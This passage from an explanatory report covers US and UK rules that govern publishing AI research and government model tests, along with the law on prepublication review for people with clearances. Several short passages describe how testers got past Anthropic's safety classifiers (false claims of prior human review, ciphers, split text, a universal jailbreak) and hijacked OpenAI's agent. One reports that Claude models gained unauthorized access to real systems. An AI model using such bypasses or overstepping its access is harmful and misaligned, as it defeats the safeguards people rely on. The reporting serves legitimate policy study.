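Marked data are the main exception. Either side can mark information that its own employees produce in the project if that information would have been a trade secret or confidential business information had it come from outside the government. It needs the other side's agreement to mark information that the other side's employees produce. Both sides must then keep the marked information from third parties for five years, with exceptions for patents, disclosures both agree to in advance, and information that becomes public through no fault of theirs. The statute makes this protection optional, but the agreement makes it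 binding on both the government and the company.

The model agreement also addresses the same problem as NIST's set text, but more narrowly. Neither side may use the other's name to advertise or otherwise promote a resulting product or service without written approval. A company could still criticize the project in a newspaper, as long as it revealed no protected information.

The Department of Energy updated its general rules in *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*, an order of August 5, 2026. Laboratories must carry out export control reviews and protect controlled unclassified information. They can start projects without separate approval for each one under a master scope of work that the department approves in advance, but a security official must specifically approve using this process for classified work. For low-risk projects, they can also change some standard clauses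 without going back to the department, so a company may have room to negotiate.

Newer terms deal with AI directly. The Genesis Mission is the department's program to speed up science and energy research with AI. The *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) from Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, contains the July 2026 terms for laboratories and their subcontractors under one of the program's funding calls. Federal money supports these projects, but the laboratories and their partners sign "bridge agreements" that use the CRADA statute to divide rights in the data.

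The terms come in an open and a proprietary version. The open version encourages the subcontractor to publish, with an acknowledgment of federal support and a disclaimer. The subcontractor needs the department's approval only for press releases, and the department may not unreasonably withhold or delay it. The proprietary version lets the subcontractor mark curated data and model data as protected, normally for up to five years. During that time, the government and its contractors may share the data with others only for confidential evaluation of the work or with the subcontractor's written permission. An AI company working as a subcontractor under the proprietary version could therefore stop government scientists from publishing its data.

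The proprietary version also restricts foreign access. For two years after the agreement ends, the company needs written approval before it gives nonpublic data to an entity under foreign control. The restriction has no end date for countries of concern such as China and Russia. Neither rule applies to free licenses to the general public, such as open-source releases. A company could thus publish a dataset under such a license without approval, but would need approval to send the same dataset, unpublished, to a British partner. If the company breaks the access rules, the department may remove the protective markings from the data.

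The table shows how these terms apply to a result that a partner finishes on March 10, assuming the result contains no classified, export-controlled or third-party information.

| Agreement | Earliest publication by the partner |
|---|---|
| 2023 consortium template | When the collective results are public, October 12 in the example |
| Energy Department model, unmarked result | Around April 9, if the partner sends its draft on March 10 and the laboratory takes the full 30 days |
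| Energy Department model, marked result | Normally after five years, or earlier if both sides agree |
| Genesis Mission, open version | When the paper is ready, unless the bridge agreement adds a review |
| Genesis Mission, proprietary version | When the partner chooses, for its own protected data, unless the bridge agreement adds a limit |

These are model terms, and the actual agreements with the largest AI developers may differ. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the Department of Energy's partners in the Genesis Mission, but the publication terms of those agreements do not appear to be public. The department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* offers companies both open and proprietary data terms, so a developer's presence on the list does not show which terms it accepted.

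Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, has one of the longest publicly known relationships with an AI developer. In July 2024, it announced a study with OpenAI on how to evaluate the biological risks of AI models (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). The laboratory later installed OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer and said it would move the machine to a classified network for researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories. The legal form and publication terms of these arrangements do not appear to be public either.

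The move to a classified network matters more for publication than the type of agreement. OpenAI describes a wider collaboration in which government scientists test its models on problems in their fields and send back structured feedback. If the scientists test the models on public chemistry problems, OpenAI could publish the lessons under terms like those of the department's model agreement. If a scientist uses a model on a weapons problem, the answer may contain secrets, and OpenAI can't publish it even if its agreement has no publication clause.

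## Do government AI testing agreements restrict what developers may publish?

There is no public evidence that a US testing agreement requires an AI developer to get approval before publishing its own research. But outsiders can't rule it out, because the government has not released the text of its agreements with developers. Companies have described some government tests in detail, so the agreements probably do not require complete silence. If a test involves secrets, the results can be classified regardless of the agreement.

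An agreement can also place different limits on each side. For example, it could bar the government's testers from revealing a model's weaknesses but let the developer describe them.

| Agreement | Is the text public? | Does it limit the developer's publications? | Does it limit the government's publications? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 memoranda between CAISI and Anthropic and OpenAI, since updated | No | Unknown | Unknown, but federal law protects the companies' trade secrets |
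| May 2026 agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No | Unknown | Unknown, but the same law applies |
| June 2026 framework for government access to models before release | The president's order is public, but the framework is not | The order does not; the framework might | Yes, the order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms |
| British government memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI (2025) | Yes | Not enforceably, because they are not legally binding | Not enforceably |

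### The agreements with CAISI

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The two sides would study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement did not mention who could publish the results.

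The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. By that description, the agreements did not require anyone to publish the results, but this does not show that they prohibited publication.

The 2024 terms are no longer current, so even someone who obtained the memoranda would not know what the companies have now agreed to. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the partnerships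 with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under "updated MOUs."

The May announcement described the tests more fully than the one in 2024. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what the models can do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Neither announcement mentioned publication. Six days later, the May announcement was gone from the Commerce Department's website, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The department did not immediately explain why.

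No copy of the developers' agreements appears to have been made public through the Freedom of Information Act either. By contrast, the Department of Energy (2024) has published its own memorandum with the Commerce Department, which covers how staff from the nuclear weapons laboratories take part in AI testing and exchange information. Developers have more commercial detail to protect than the Energy Department does, but CAISI could black out that detail and still release the publication terms.

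The 2023 template for NIST's AI consortium left tests of specific models to separate agreements, so the consortium's terms don't establish what developers may publish about those tests. A memorandum of understanding doesn't rule out restrictions, since the parties can sign a binding confidentiality agreement alongside it.

### What the companies have disclosed

The best evidence about the terms is what companies published while the agreements were in force. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described flaws that government testers had found in their products.

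Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The testers attacked Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers," programs that monitor a model's conversations and block dangerous ones. They found that an attacker could get past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers and split harmful text into pieces that looked innocent on their own. Finally, they developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on many different requests, which led Anthropic to restructure its defenses rather than fix a single flaw.

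OpenAI disclosed two previously unknown flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

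CAISI evidently did not object to OpenAI and Anthropic publishing posts about the improvements that came from its work, since NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) directed readers to those posts.

Given these posts, a total ban on discussing government tests is very unlikely, at least under the terms in force in 2025. The posts don't show whether CAISI saw drafts first or asked the companies to leave anything out. The companies were also mostly describing problems they had dealt with, as is common in computer security, where the finder and the manufacturer often wait for a repair before publishing. It would be a harder test if a company wanted to publish a serious flaw and CAISI objected, but no such dispute is public.

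System cards, the reports that developers issue with new models, vary in how much they reveal. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, named the US and British institutes and listed the risks they had tested for, including biological and cyber risks, but did not give the test scores. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent, from July 2025, gave more detail about the British tests, including attacks that UK AISI had found. When a score is missing, a reader can't tell whether the government forbade the company to publish it, the testers never shared it, or the company chose to omit it.

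### What CAISI has published

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. It has published far fewer reports on named models. A timeline by the EA Crux Project dates the first joint US and British evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to November 2024, and the two institutes published one on OpenAI's o1 the following month. The later reports that are easiest to find cover Chinese models. In one, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

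The gap is probably smaller than it appears from the raw numbers, since CAISI may have counted several rounds of testing on one model as separate evaluations. The gap also does not prove that the agreements forbid publication. CAISI may have lacked the staff to write a public report on every test, or some results may have been too dangerous to release.

One reason is probably that CAISI does not need a Chinese developer's cooperation. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI can test them without signing an agreement or receiving confidential material. When an American company lends CAISI an unreleased model, CAISI's testers see trade secrets. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority can lose the job and go to prison for up to a year. That law applies even if the MOU has no confidentiality clause. CAISI may therefore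 be freer to publish about Chinese models than about the American ones, to which it has much better access.

In June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays that report, adds that CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations internally.

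The pause was not complete or did not last. CAISI posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. The assessment is listed on NIST's page for CAISI, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is titled with the new name the center had by November 2026. Officials may have lifted the pause, or may never have meant it to cover Chinese models.

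More recently, the White House asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News that raised concerns about CAISI's independence. A White House instruction to CAISI staff does not bind developers, but it could still affect what the public learns. If CAISI is not allowed to publish a test, only the company can describe it.

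### When tests take place in classified settings

The May 2026 agreements allow CAISI to test models in classified settings. This affects publication more than any terms the companies are likely to have negotiated, because an MOU can't declassify information. On its own page, CAISI describes its role as leading "unclassified evaluations," so other agencies may lead the classified tests.

A government test of an AI model can use or produce secrets. Testers may write questions from intelligence about a foreign weapons program, or let the model act on a copy of a military network. The questions are then classified, and so are any answers or scores that would reveal them. Testers may also discover something new, such as an attack method that no agency had recorded. Government staff produced that finding, so officials may be able to classify it too.

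In most cases the developer never receives classified findings, so it can't publish them. Testers can't share these findings with employees who lack security clearances. Cleared employees may receive them, but can't pass them to uncleared colleagues or put them in a system card. Running a model on a classified computer does not make the developer's earlier tests or its own copy of the model classified.

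Suppose a developer lends CAISI a model for a test against a copy of a military network. The developer can publish its own score on a public hacking benchmark unless it has agreed not to. If the testers write an unclassified summary for the developer, the agreement determines whether the developer can quote it. The developer can't publish the model's success rate on the military network if that figure is classified. It can fix a weakness the testers report to it, but it has to explain the fix carefully, because a precise explanation could reveal what they found. A developer that wants to report the tests should therefore ask, before testing begins, for an unclassified summary and written permission to publish it.

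Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, has tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build one. Anthropic says in the Claude Opus 4 system card that it does not publish the results. It also says that NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with it, to protect sensitive nuclear information, so Anthropic does not have most of the detail.

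A developer's private tests carry the most legal risk when they concern nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about weapons design as "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it, and the government interprets this to apply no matter who produced the information. A model that worked out a correct design detail from public physics textbooks could therefore produce restricted data on a private company's server, even if the government had no part in the test.

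A joint project with the government on nuclear weapons can still have publishable results. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the Energy Department's laboratories, that tells dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, such as a student's question about reactors. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. NNSA had supplied a list of warning signs in a form that Anthropic's technical staff could use, so the company could describe the classifier without revealing how its models had performed in NNSA's tests.

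### The June 2026 framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, to set up a second route for government testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns "covered frontier models," models with advanced abilities to attack or defend computer systems.

The first is a classified process for measuring those abilities. The NSA director decides which models are covered, and agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." A developer may therefore learn that its model is covered without learning the score behind the decision. The order does not specify whether the developer may announce the decision.

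The second is a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Accounts of the order often describe this instead as a 30-day review before public release. The public may have to wait longer, since the trusted partners can have the model for some time first.

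The government's access is subject to confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements, which probably protect the developer from leaks by officials. The order doesn't require a developer to submit or delay a paper during the 30 days. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing new models. That wording covers models, not research papers, and doesn't stop a company from voluntarily accepting a restriction.

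The detailed terms are in the framework, which the administration finished around August 1 and has kept private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was expected to set the rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to The Next Web. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version when they presented it to companies in early August, so the companies have been working largely from memory. It also reported that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that their models cause before release. Companies can presumably still report incidents on their own initiative, as Anthropic did on July 30 when it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

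The framework is voluntary, but companies have reason to cooperate even with informal requests. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both for all users the next day, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The dispute concerned access to models, not papers about them, but a company that has just faced such restrictions might hesitate to publish something officials have asked it to withhold.

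### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The group narrowed its request in mid-September to four types of record, including the framework's text and its legal basis.

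The administration refused to produce the key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director sent the refusal in a letter dated October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the letter and its index, which list 30 records totaling 60 pages. The government withheld all of them in full and maintained that it could not release even parts. One of the records is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31.

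The government's main ground for withholding the framework is the exemption for classified information. But in August, The Next Web reported an official as saying that the framework was not designated as classified, although the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models were. The official added that the government would not necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified. The official may have been imprecise, or the government may have classified the framework later. President Obama's order on classification allows the government to classify a document even after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part personally and the government has not already properly released the information to the public.

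If the framework is classified, company employees who learned its contents under a security clearance can't describe them to anyone without a clearance. If it isn't classified, the companies that have seen it are bound only by whatever they promised, and a company that promised nothing could publish its own summary.

The index also lists 28 messages, nearly all emails to AI companies, that identify the trusted partners the government had cleared to use a model early. The government withheld these as classified too, and as confidential business information, because it had derived the names from customer lists that the companies submitted. A developer may therefore not be free to publish which of its customers officials approved, because that selection is the government's information even though the customer list remains the developer's own. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds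 in the documents it reviewed in early November.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain is more open about some of its agreements. It published memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. They describe broad cooperation on AI, including security, and are not legally binding, so they give neither company an enforceable duty to submit papers. Anthropic has also referred to separate agreements under which CAISI and UK AISI tested its classifiers. The detailed testing terms do not appear to be public in either country.

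UK AISI publicly described its approach in February 2024. It said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. It would publish selected results but withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. This policy governs what the institute publishes and does not bind developers. It leaves much to the institute's judgment, since a serious finding about a model will often be sensitive.

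The UK AI Security Institute has nevertheless published some alarming results. On December 1, 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute also said the task was easier because it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

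Nothing as recent or specific is easy to find in what CAISI has published on American models. But the British report does not settle what UK AISI could publish against a developer's wishes, because OpenAI had little reason to object. OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute concluded that its results supported that rating.

### When the developer limits the testers

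Much of the secrecy around model testing protects the companies rather than the government. A tester with deep access can learn how a safeguard works, what a company plans to release and where its models fail. UK AISI, for example, received nonpublic prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards and versions of its models without safeguards. A company that hands over such material will usually want some say in what the testers publish.

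The clearest public terms come from agreements with private evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

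The effect of a company's right to redact confidential material depends on who decides what is confidential. A company has good reason to remove the exact wording of an attack that still works, but less reason to remove the attack's success rate, which would help customers judge the product and be of little use to an attacker. If the company alone decides, a narrow power to redact can become a broad one. An evaluator can protect itself by negotiating the right to mark the company's cuts, so that readers at least know something is missing.

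It is unclear whether CAISI has accepted similar terms. An agency has more bargaining power than a nonprofit, but its testing depends just as much on voluntary access. A company that dislikes the publication terms can decline to share its next model. CAISI also has to follow the Trade Secrets Act, which does not bind METR. A government test of an American model may therefore go unpublished to protect the company's confidentiality, even if no official wanted the result kept secret.

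## What must a person with a security clearance submit before publishing?

A security clearance is an official finding that a person may see classified information. The duty to submit a manuscript before publishing comes mainly from the nondisclosure agreements people sign before they get access, not from the clearance itself. The standard agreement, SF 312, forbids signers to disclose classified information but doesn't require them to submit drafts. Form 4414, the agreement for sensitive intelligence, does require drafts on certain subjects, as do the agreements that the CIA and some other agencies use. These duties last for life, so researchers who have left government work need to know which forms they signed.

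### The agreements and what they cover

A person who signs SF 312 promises to "never divulge classified information to anyone" who isn't authorized to receive it (Judge Paul Niemeyer, quoting the form in *Edgar v. Haines*, 2021). A signer who is unsure whether something is classified must check with an authorized official before disclosing it. Someone who has signed only SF 312 can publish a paper that plainly contains no classified information without asking first, but bears the risk of being wrong.

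Form 4414 covers sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is classified information about intelligence sources, methods or analysis kept under extra access controls. Signers must submit any writing, even fiction, that contains SCI or purports to. They must also submit descriptions of activities that produce or relate to SCI, and anything they have reason to believe is "derived from SCI." They must do this before showing the draft to anyone without SCI access, which for a scientist usually includes co-authors and peer reviewers, and they need written permission to release it. The form gives the agency 30 working days to respond.

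The CIA's agreement is broader, covering writing with "any mention of intelligence data or activities" as well as anything that might be based on classified information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, uses a nearly identical agreement. The CIA has made its employees sign comprehensive secrecy agreements since its founding, but The Intercept (2019) reported that review duties spread widely in the 1980s, after President Reagan ordered everyone with SCI access to accept them.

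Contractors' employees sign SF 312 and Form 4414 in their own names, as federal employees do. Agencies also have review policies, some of which require more than the forms do.

| Agreement or policy | Who it covers | What they must submit | Time for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SF 312 | Anyone with access to classified information | No drafts, but they must check doubtful information | None set |
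| Form 4414 | Anyone with access to SCI | Writing that contains SCI, describes related activities or may derive from it | 30 working days |
| CIA agreement and regulation | CIA staff and others who signed its agreement | Writing about the CIA or intelligence, or based on classified information | 30 days as a general rule |
| ODNI policy | Current and former ODNI staff | Anything that discusses ODNI, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days, if resources allow |
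| Defense Department policy | Current and former staff, service members and contractors | Official department information on military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to it | None set |
| NSA policy | Current and former NSA staff | Material that they are not sure is unclassified and approved for release | 25 days, as a goal |

This section relies on Niemeyer's description of the policies, some of which have since changed. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2022), the Defense Department revised its two main instructions after Niemeyer's ruling. The brief also cites a February 2021 version of the NSA policy, while Niemeyer relied on the 2017 version. An author therefore has to ask the agency for its current text.

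Niemeyer quoted the CIA regulation as covering writing that mentions the CIA or intelligence on a subject about which the author had classified access. The Department of Justice described writing that mentions the CIA or intelligence and writing on a subject about which the author had classified access as two separate categories. On that reading, a former CIA engineer who had classified access to work on speech recognition would have to submit a paper on speech recognition even if it never mentioned intelligence.

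The Defense Department's policy is harder to apply to former contractors who signed only SF 312. The policy asks them to submit drafts, but they never promised to. The department could argue that, even without an express promise, the government may impose reasonable limits on people it trusts with secrets. Submitting a paper that concerns the classified work is safer, even if the author believes it contains no secrets.

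### Victor Marchetti and the limit to classified information

The courts first settled how far such an agreement can go in the case of Victor Marchetti, who had been executive assistant to the CIA's deputy director and left the agency in 1969 after 14 years. He published a novel about a fictional intelligence agency and a critical article in *The Nation*, then offered publishers an account of his own experiences. In 1972 the government won an order requiring him to submit anything he wrote about intelligence 30 days before release.

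In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), Chief Judge Clement Haynsworth upheld the order on appeal but narrowed it. The CIA could hold Marchetti to the secrecy agreement he signed when he joined, but only for classified information that was not already public. The court refused to enforce the oath he signed when he left to the extent that it covered unclassified information. Marchetti kept the right to criticize the CIA "as any other citizen may."

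Haynsworth gave the CIA at most 30 days to answer each submission, because a long delay would make the restraint unreasonable. If the agency refused permission, Marchetti had to challenge the refusal in court himself. The court could then consider only whether the information was classified and whether someone had already made it public, not whether the classification was justified. Judge James Craven agreed with the result but thought judges should be able to overturn an arbitrary classification.

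Marchetti then submitted a book, *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. The government demanded 339 deletions and cut the number to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the book. The government evidently didn't need about half of the deletions it first demanded, so an author who accepts the first set of redactions may be giving up too much. In the follow-up case, *Alfred Knopf Inc v. Colby* (1975), the same court moved closer to Craven's view, holding that the government could suppress a passage only if it was both classified and eligible for classification under the president's order.

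### Frank Snepp and the profits from an unreviewed book

Marchetti's case left open what happens to an author who reveals no secrets but skips the review. Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and served in Vietnam. He had promised not to publish anything about the agency or intelligence "without specific prior approval by the Agency," and signed a similar promise when he left in 1976. He then wrote *Decent Interval*, a book about CIA activities in South Vietnam. He let officials believe he would submit it for review, but published it without doing so. By the time the government sued, he had received about $60,000 in advances.

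For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. The trial court still ordered Snepp to submit his future writing and imposed a constructive trust on his profits, which required him to hand them over to the government. The appeals court kept the order about future writing but removed the constructive trust, reasoning that Snepp had a First Amendment right to publish unclassified information and that his duty of trust extended only to secrets. The appeals court said the government could recover nominal damages, and perhaps punitive damages if a jury found that he had deceived the agency.

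The Supreme Court restored the trust by six votes to three in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). The majority held that Snepp had broken his duty by denying the CIA the chance to check the manuscript, whether or not it contained secrets. It reasoned that a former officer who relies on his own judgment may reveal something that looks harmless to him but that the agency, with its wider knowledge, would recognize as damaging. The majority also relied on testimony from the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, that some foreign sources had stopped working with the agency after Snepp's book and others like it appeared.

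The majority chose a constructive trust because the alternatives were weak. Nobody could measure the harm in money, and nominal damages would deter no one. To win punitive damages, the government might have to reveal in court the secrets it wanted to protect. A constructive trust avoids this problem and takes only what the author earned from the breach.

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the dissent, which William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall joined. His best argument was that Snepp's profits came from his own legitimate work rather than from the breach. The book contained no secrets, so the CIA would have had to clear it word for word if Snepp had submitted it. Stevens therefore thought that the government would gain unfairly by taking the profits. He also pointed out that neither Congress nor Snepp's contracts had provided for this remedy. He compared the agreement to a promise not to compete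 with a former employer, which courts enforce only as far as is reasonable. He objected that the Court had decided a new question about free speech without full briefing or argument, although the government had said that punitive damages were enough to protect its interests.

The majority has the better argument on deterrence, since an officer who faces no penalty for skipping review when the book turns out to contain no secrets has little reason to submit it. But its remedy of taking the profits suits research poorly, because scientists usually earn nothing from a journal article. A cleared researcher has more to fear from an order controlling future papers, or from losing the clearance and the job that depends on it. The researcher could also be prosecuted if the paper contains secrets.

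The government has also used the remedy against technical staff. Edward Snowden, who had worked for the CIA and for NSA contractors, published a memoir in 2019 without submitting it for review. In 2020 a court awarded the government more than $5 million from his book and speeches.

SF 312 also has a narrower profits term, under which signers give the government any royalties from disclosing classified information. A person who signed only SF 312 and published a book containing no classified information would not owe the government its profits under that term. It is an open question whether a court would impose a constructive trust without an express promise to submit.

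### How a review works

1. The author sends the draft to the agency that gave the access. For Defense Department work, that usually means the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review, which also advises on company papers.
2. The reviewers look for protected information. The CIA reviews former employees' work "solely" for classified information and may not refuse permission just because a passage is embarrassing. The Defense Department also looks for controlled unclassified and export-controlled information, so a technical paper can run into trouble there even if it contains nothing classified.
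3. If the draft concerns another agency's secrets, the reviewers refer it there. According to the complaint in *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* (2019), the CIA sent one former officer's manuscript to the Defense Department in this way.
4. The agency clears the draft, marks passages for removal or proposes new wording. The author can point to public sources and suggest alternatives.
5. If they still disagree, the author can appeal within the agency. The CIA promises its "best efforts" to decide an appeal within 30 days.
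6. After that, the author can go to court. An author who wins may be able to recover legal fees under the Equal Access to Justice Act, as Bailey notes in the *National Security Law Journal*.

Prepublication review covers only material that belongs to the author. Bailey describes how a court made Pfeiffer, a former CIA employee, return a copy he had kept of a report he wrote for the agency. The report was government property, so he had no right to submit it for review. Likewise, an engineer who writes up a model test for an agency can't take the report home and submit it for review as a future paper.

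### What a court can do about a redaction

The leading case on redactions concerns Ralph McGehee, a former CIA officer. On March 20, 1981, he submitted an article to the agency for review, as required. The article accused the CIA of spreading false information about El Salvador and gave examples from other countries. Four days later, the CIA withheld several passages as secret. *The Nation* published the rest, and McGehee sued.

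McGehee lost, but Judge Patricia Wald's opinion in *McGehee v. Casey* (1983) gave authors more protection than Marchetti had received. Courts must review the classification decision afresh. They should defer to the CIA's judgment about the harm publication would cause only if the agency gives reasons "with reasonable specificity" and connects them logically to the deleted words. The judge normally reads the agency's explanation in private.

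Wald also held that the government may not censor either unclassified material or information that an author got from public sources. Authors must identify those sources themselves, because the CIA can't be expected to search everything ever published. A scientist who submits a paper should therefore attach a reference for each technical claim that might worry a reviewer.

The court didn't decide whether one category of information that officials may classify, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security," is too vague, a question that matters for AI. Wald noted that the category's definition partly relies on the vague term it is meant to clarify, but the CIA had not used the category against McGehee. President Obama's current order still contains a scientific category of this kind. A researcher whose paper the government censored on that ground alone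 could argue that the category is too vague, which McGehee could not. The argument would not help with cryptology, which the order lists separately.

### Danny Stillman's book on Chinese nuclear weapons

The dispute closest to technical research involved Danny Stillman, who had led intelligence work at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The University of California then ran the laboratory for the government, so Stillman worked for a contractor. He visited China repeatedly during the 1990s, including after he retired in 1993, and toured nuclear weapons facilities and talked to their scientists. He submitted his book, *Inside China's Nuclear Weapons Program*, for review in January 2000.

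The government at first refused to let Stillman publish any of it. He sued in 2001, and officials then cleared most of the text but withheld some passages. The trial judge ordered the government to let Stillman's lawyer see those passages so that the lawyer could argue about them. In 2003 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that order. It told the judge to first try to use written statements from the government and Stillman to decide whether the passages were properly classified. If they were, Stillman had no First Amendment right to publish them. In 2007 the judge ruled for the government.

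Much of Stillman's material came from what Chinese scientists had told and shown him rather than from American files. An AI researcher with a clearance therefore can't assume that a finding is free to publish just because it came from a foreign laboratory or a conversation at a conference. Litigation can also take too long to help someone in a fast-moving field. Stillman waited seven years for a ruling, and most findings about a particular AI model would be worthless by then.

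### How long reviews take

Recent official figures on the number of submissions and the average wait are hard to find. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of D.C., the national ACLU asked 19 federal agencies in March 2016 for their review standards and records of how they applied them. Most disclosed nothing, and the agencies it sued began releasing records only afterwards. The best public evidence on delay comes from four authors who described their reviews in the *Edgar* case.

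| Author and book | Reviewing agencies | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy Edgar, on NSA surveillance | ODNI, CIA and NSA | October 2016 to January 2017 | He accepted redactions that he disagreed with, partly to avoid delay |
| Richard Immerman, on the CIA's history | ODNI and CIA | January to July 2013, plus an appeal | He published about 80% of the text that they had first redacted |
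| Melvin Goodman, on his CIA career | CIA | 11 months | He believed that the changes were meant to spare the CIA embarrassment |
| Mark Fallon, on the interrogation of prisoners | Defense Department and others | January to August 2017 | The reviewers made 113 redactions |

These are the authors' own accounts, and no court tested them at trial. Because the authors were suing over the system, their worst experiences are probably not typical. Goodman submitted nine books, and most of the reviews took less than two months. All four examples are books, and a ten-page conference paper should take less time. But its technical details may have to go to several agencies, and the review can't finish until the last one responds.

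Immerman's appeal is the most telling of the four because the reviewers restored 80% of what they had removed, which suggests their first decision was much too cautious. Edgar might also have won back some of his text, but he wanted to publish on time and stay on good terms with the reviewers. A researcher facing a conference deadline would be under the same pressure.

### The challenge in Edgar v. Haines

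The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sued in April 2019 on behalf of these four authors and Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine Corps officer. Bhagwati had published a memoir about sexism, racism and sexual violence in the military without submitting it for review. She was certain her future work would contain no secrets and did not plan to submit it either.

The five argued that the policies of the CIA, NSA, Defense Department and ODNI were unconstitutional as a whole; they did not challenge the redactions in any particular book. They said that phrases such as "pertains to" and "might be based upon" left former employees unsure what to submit, and that the policies gave censors too much discretion and set no binding deadlines. The ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines* page also says that officials sometimes gave favored authors faster and more sympathetic reviews.

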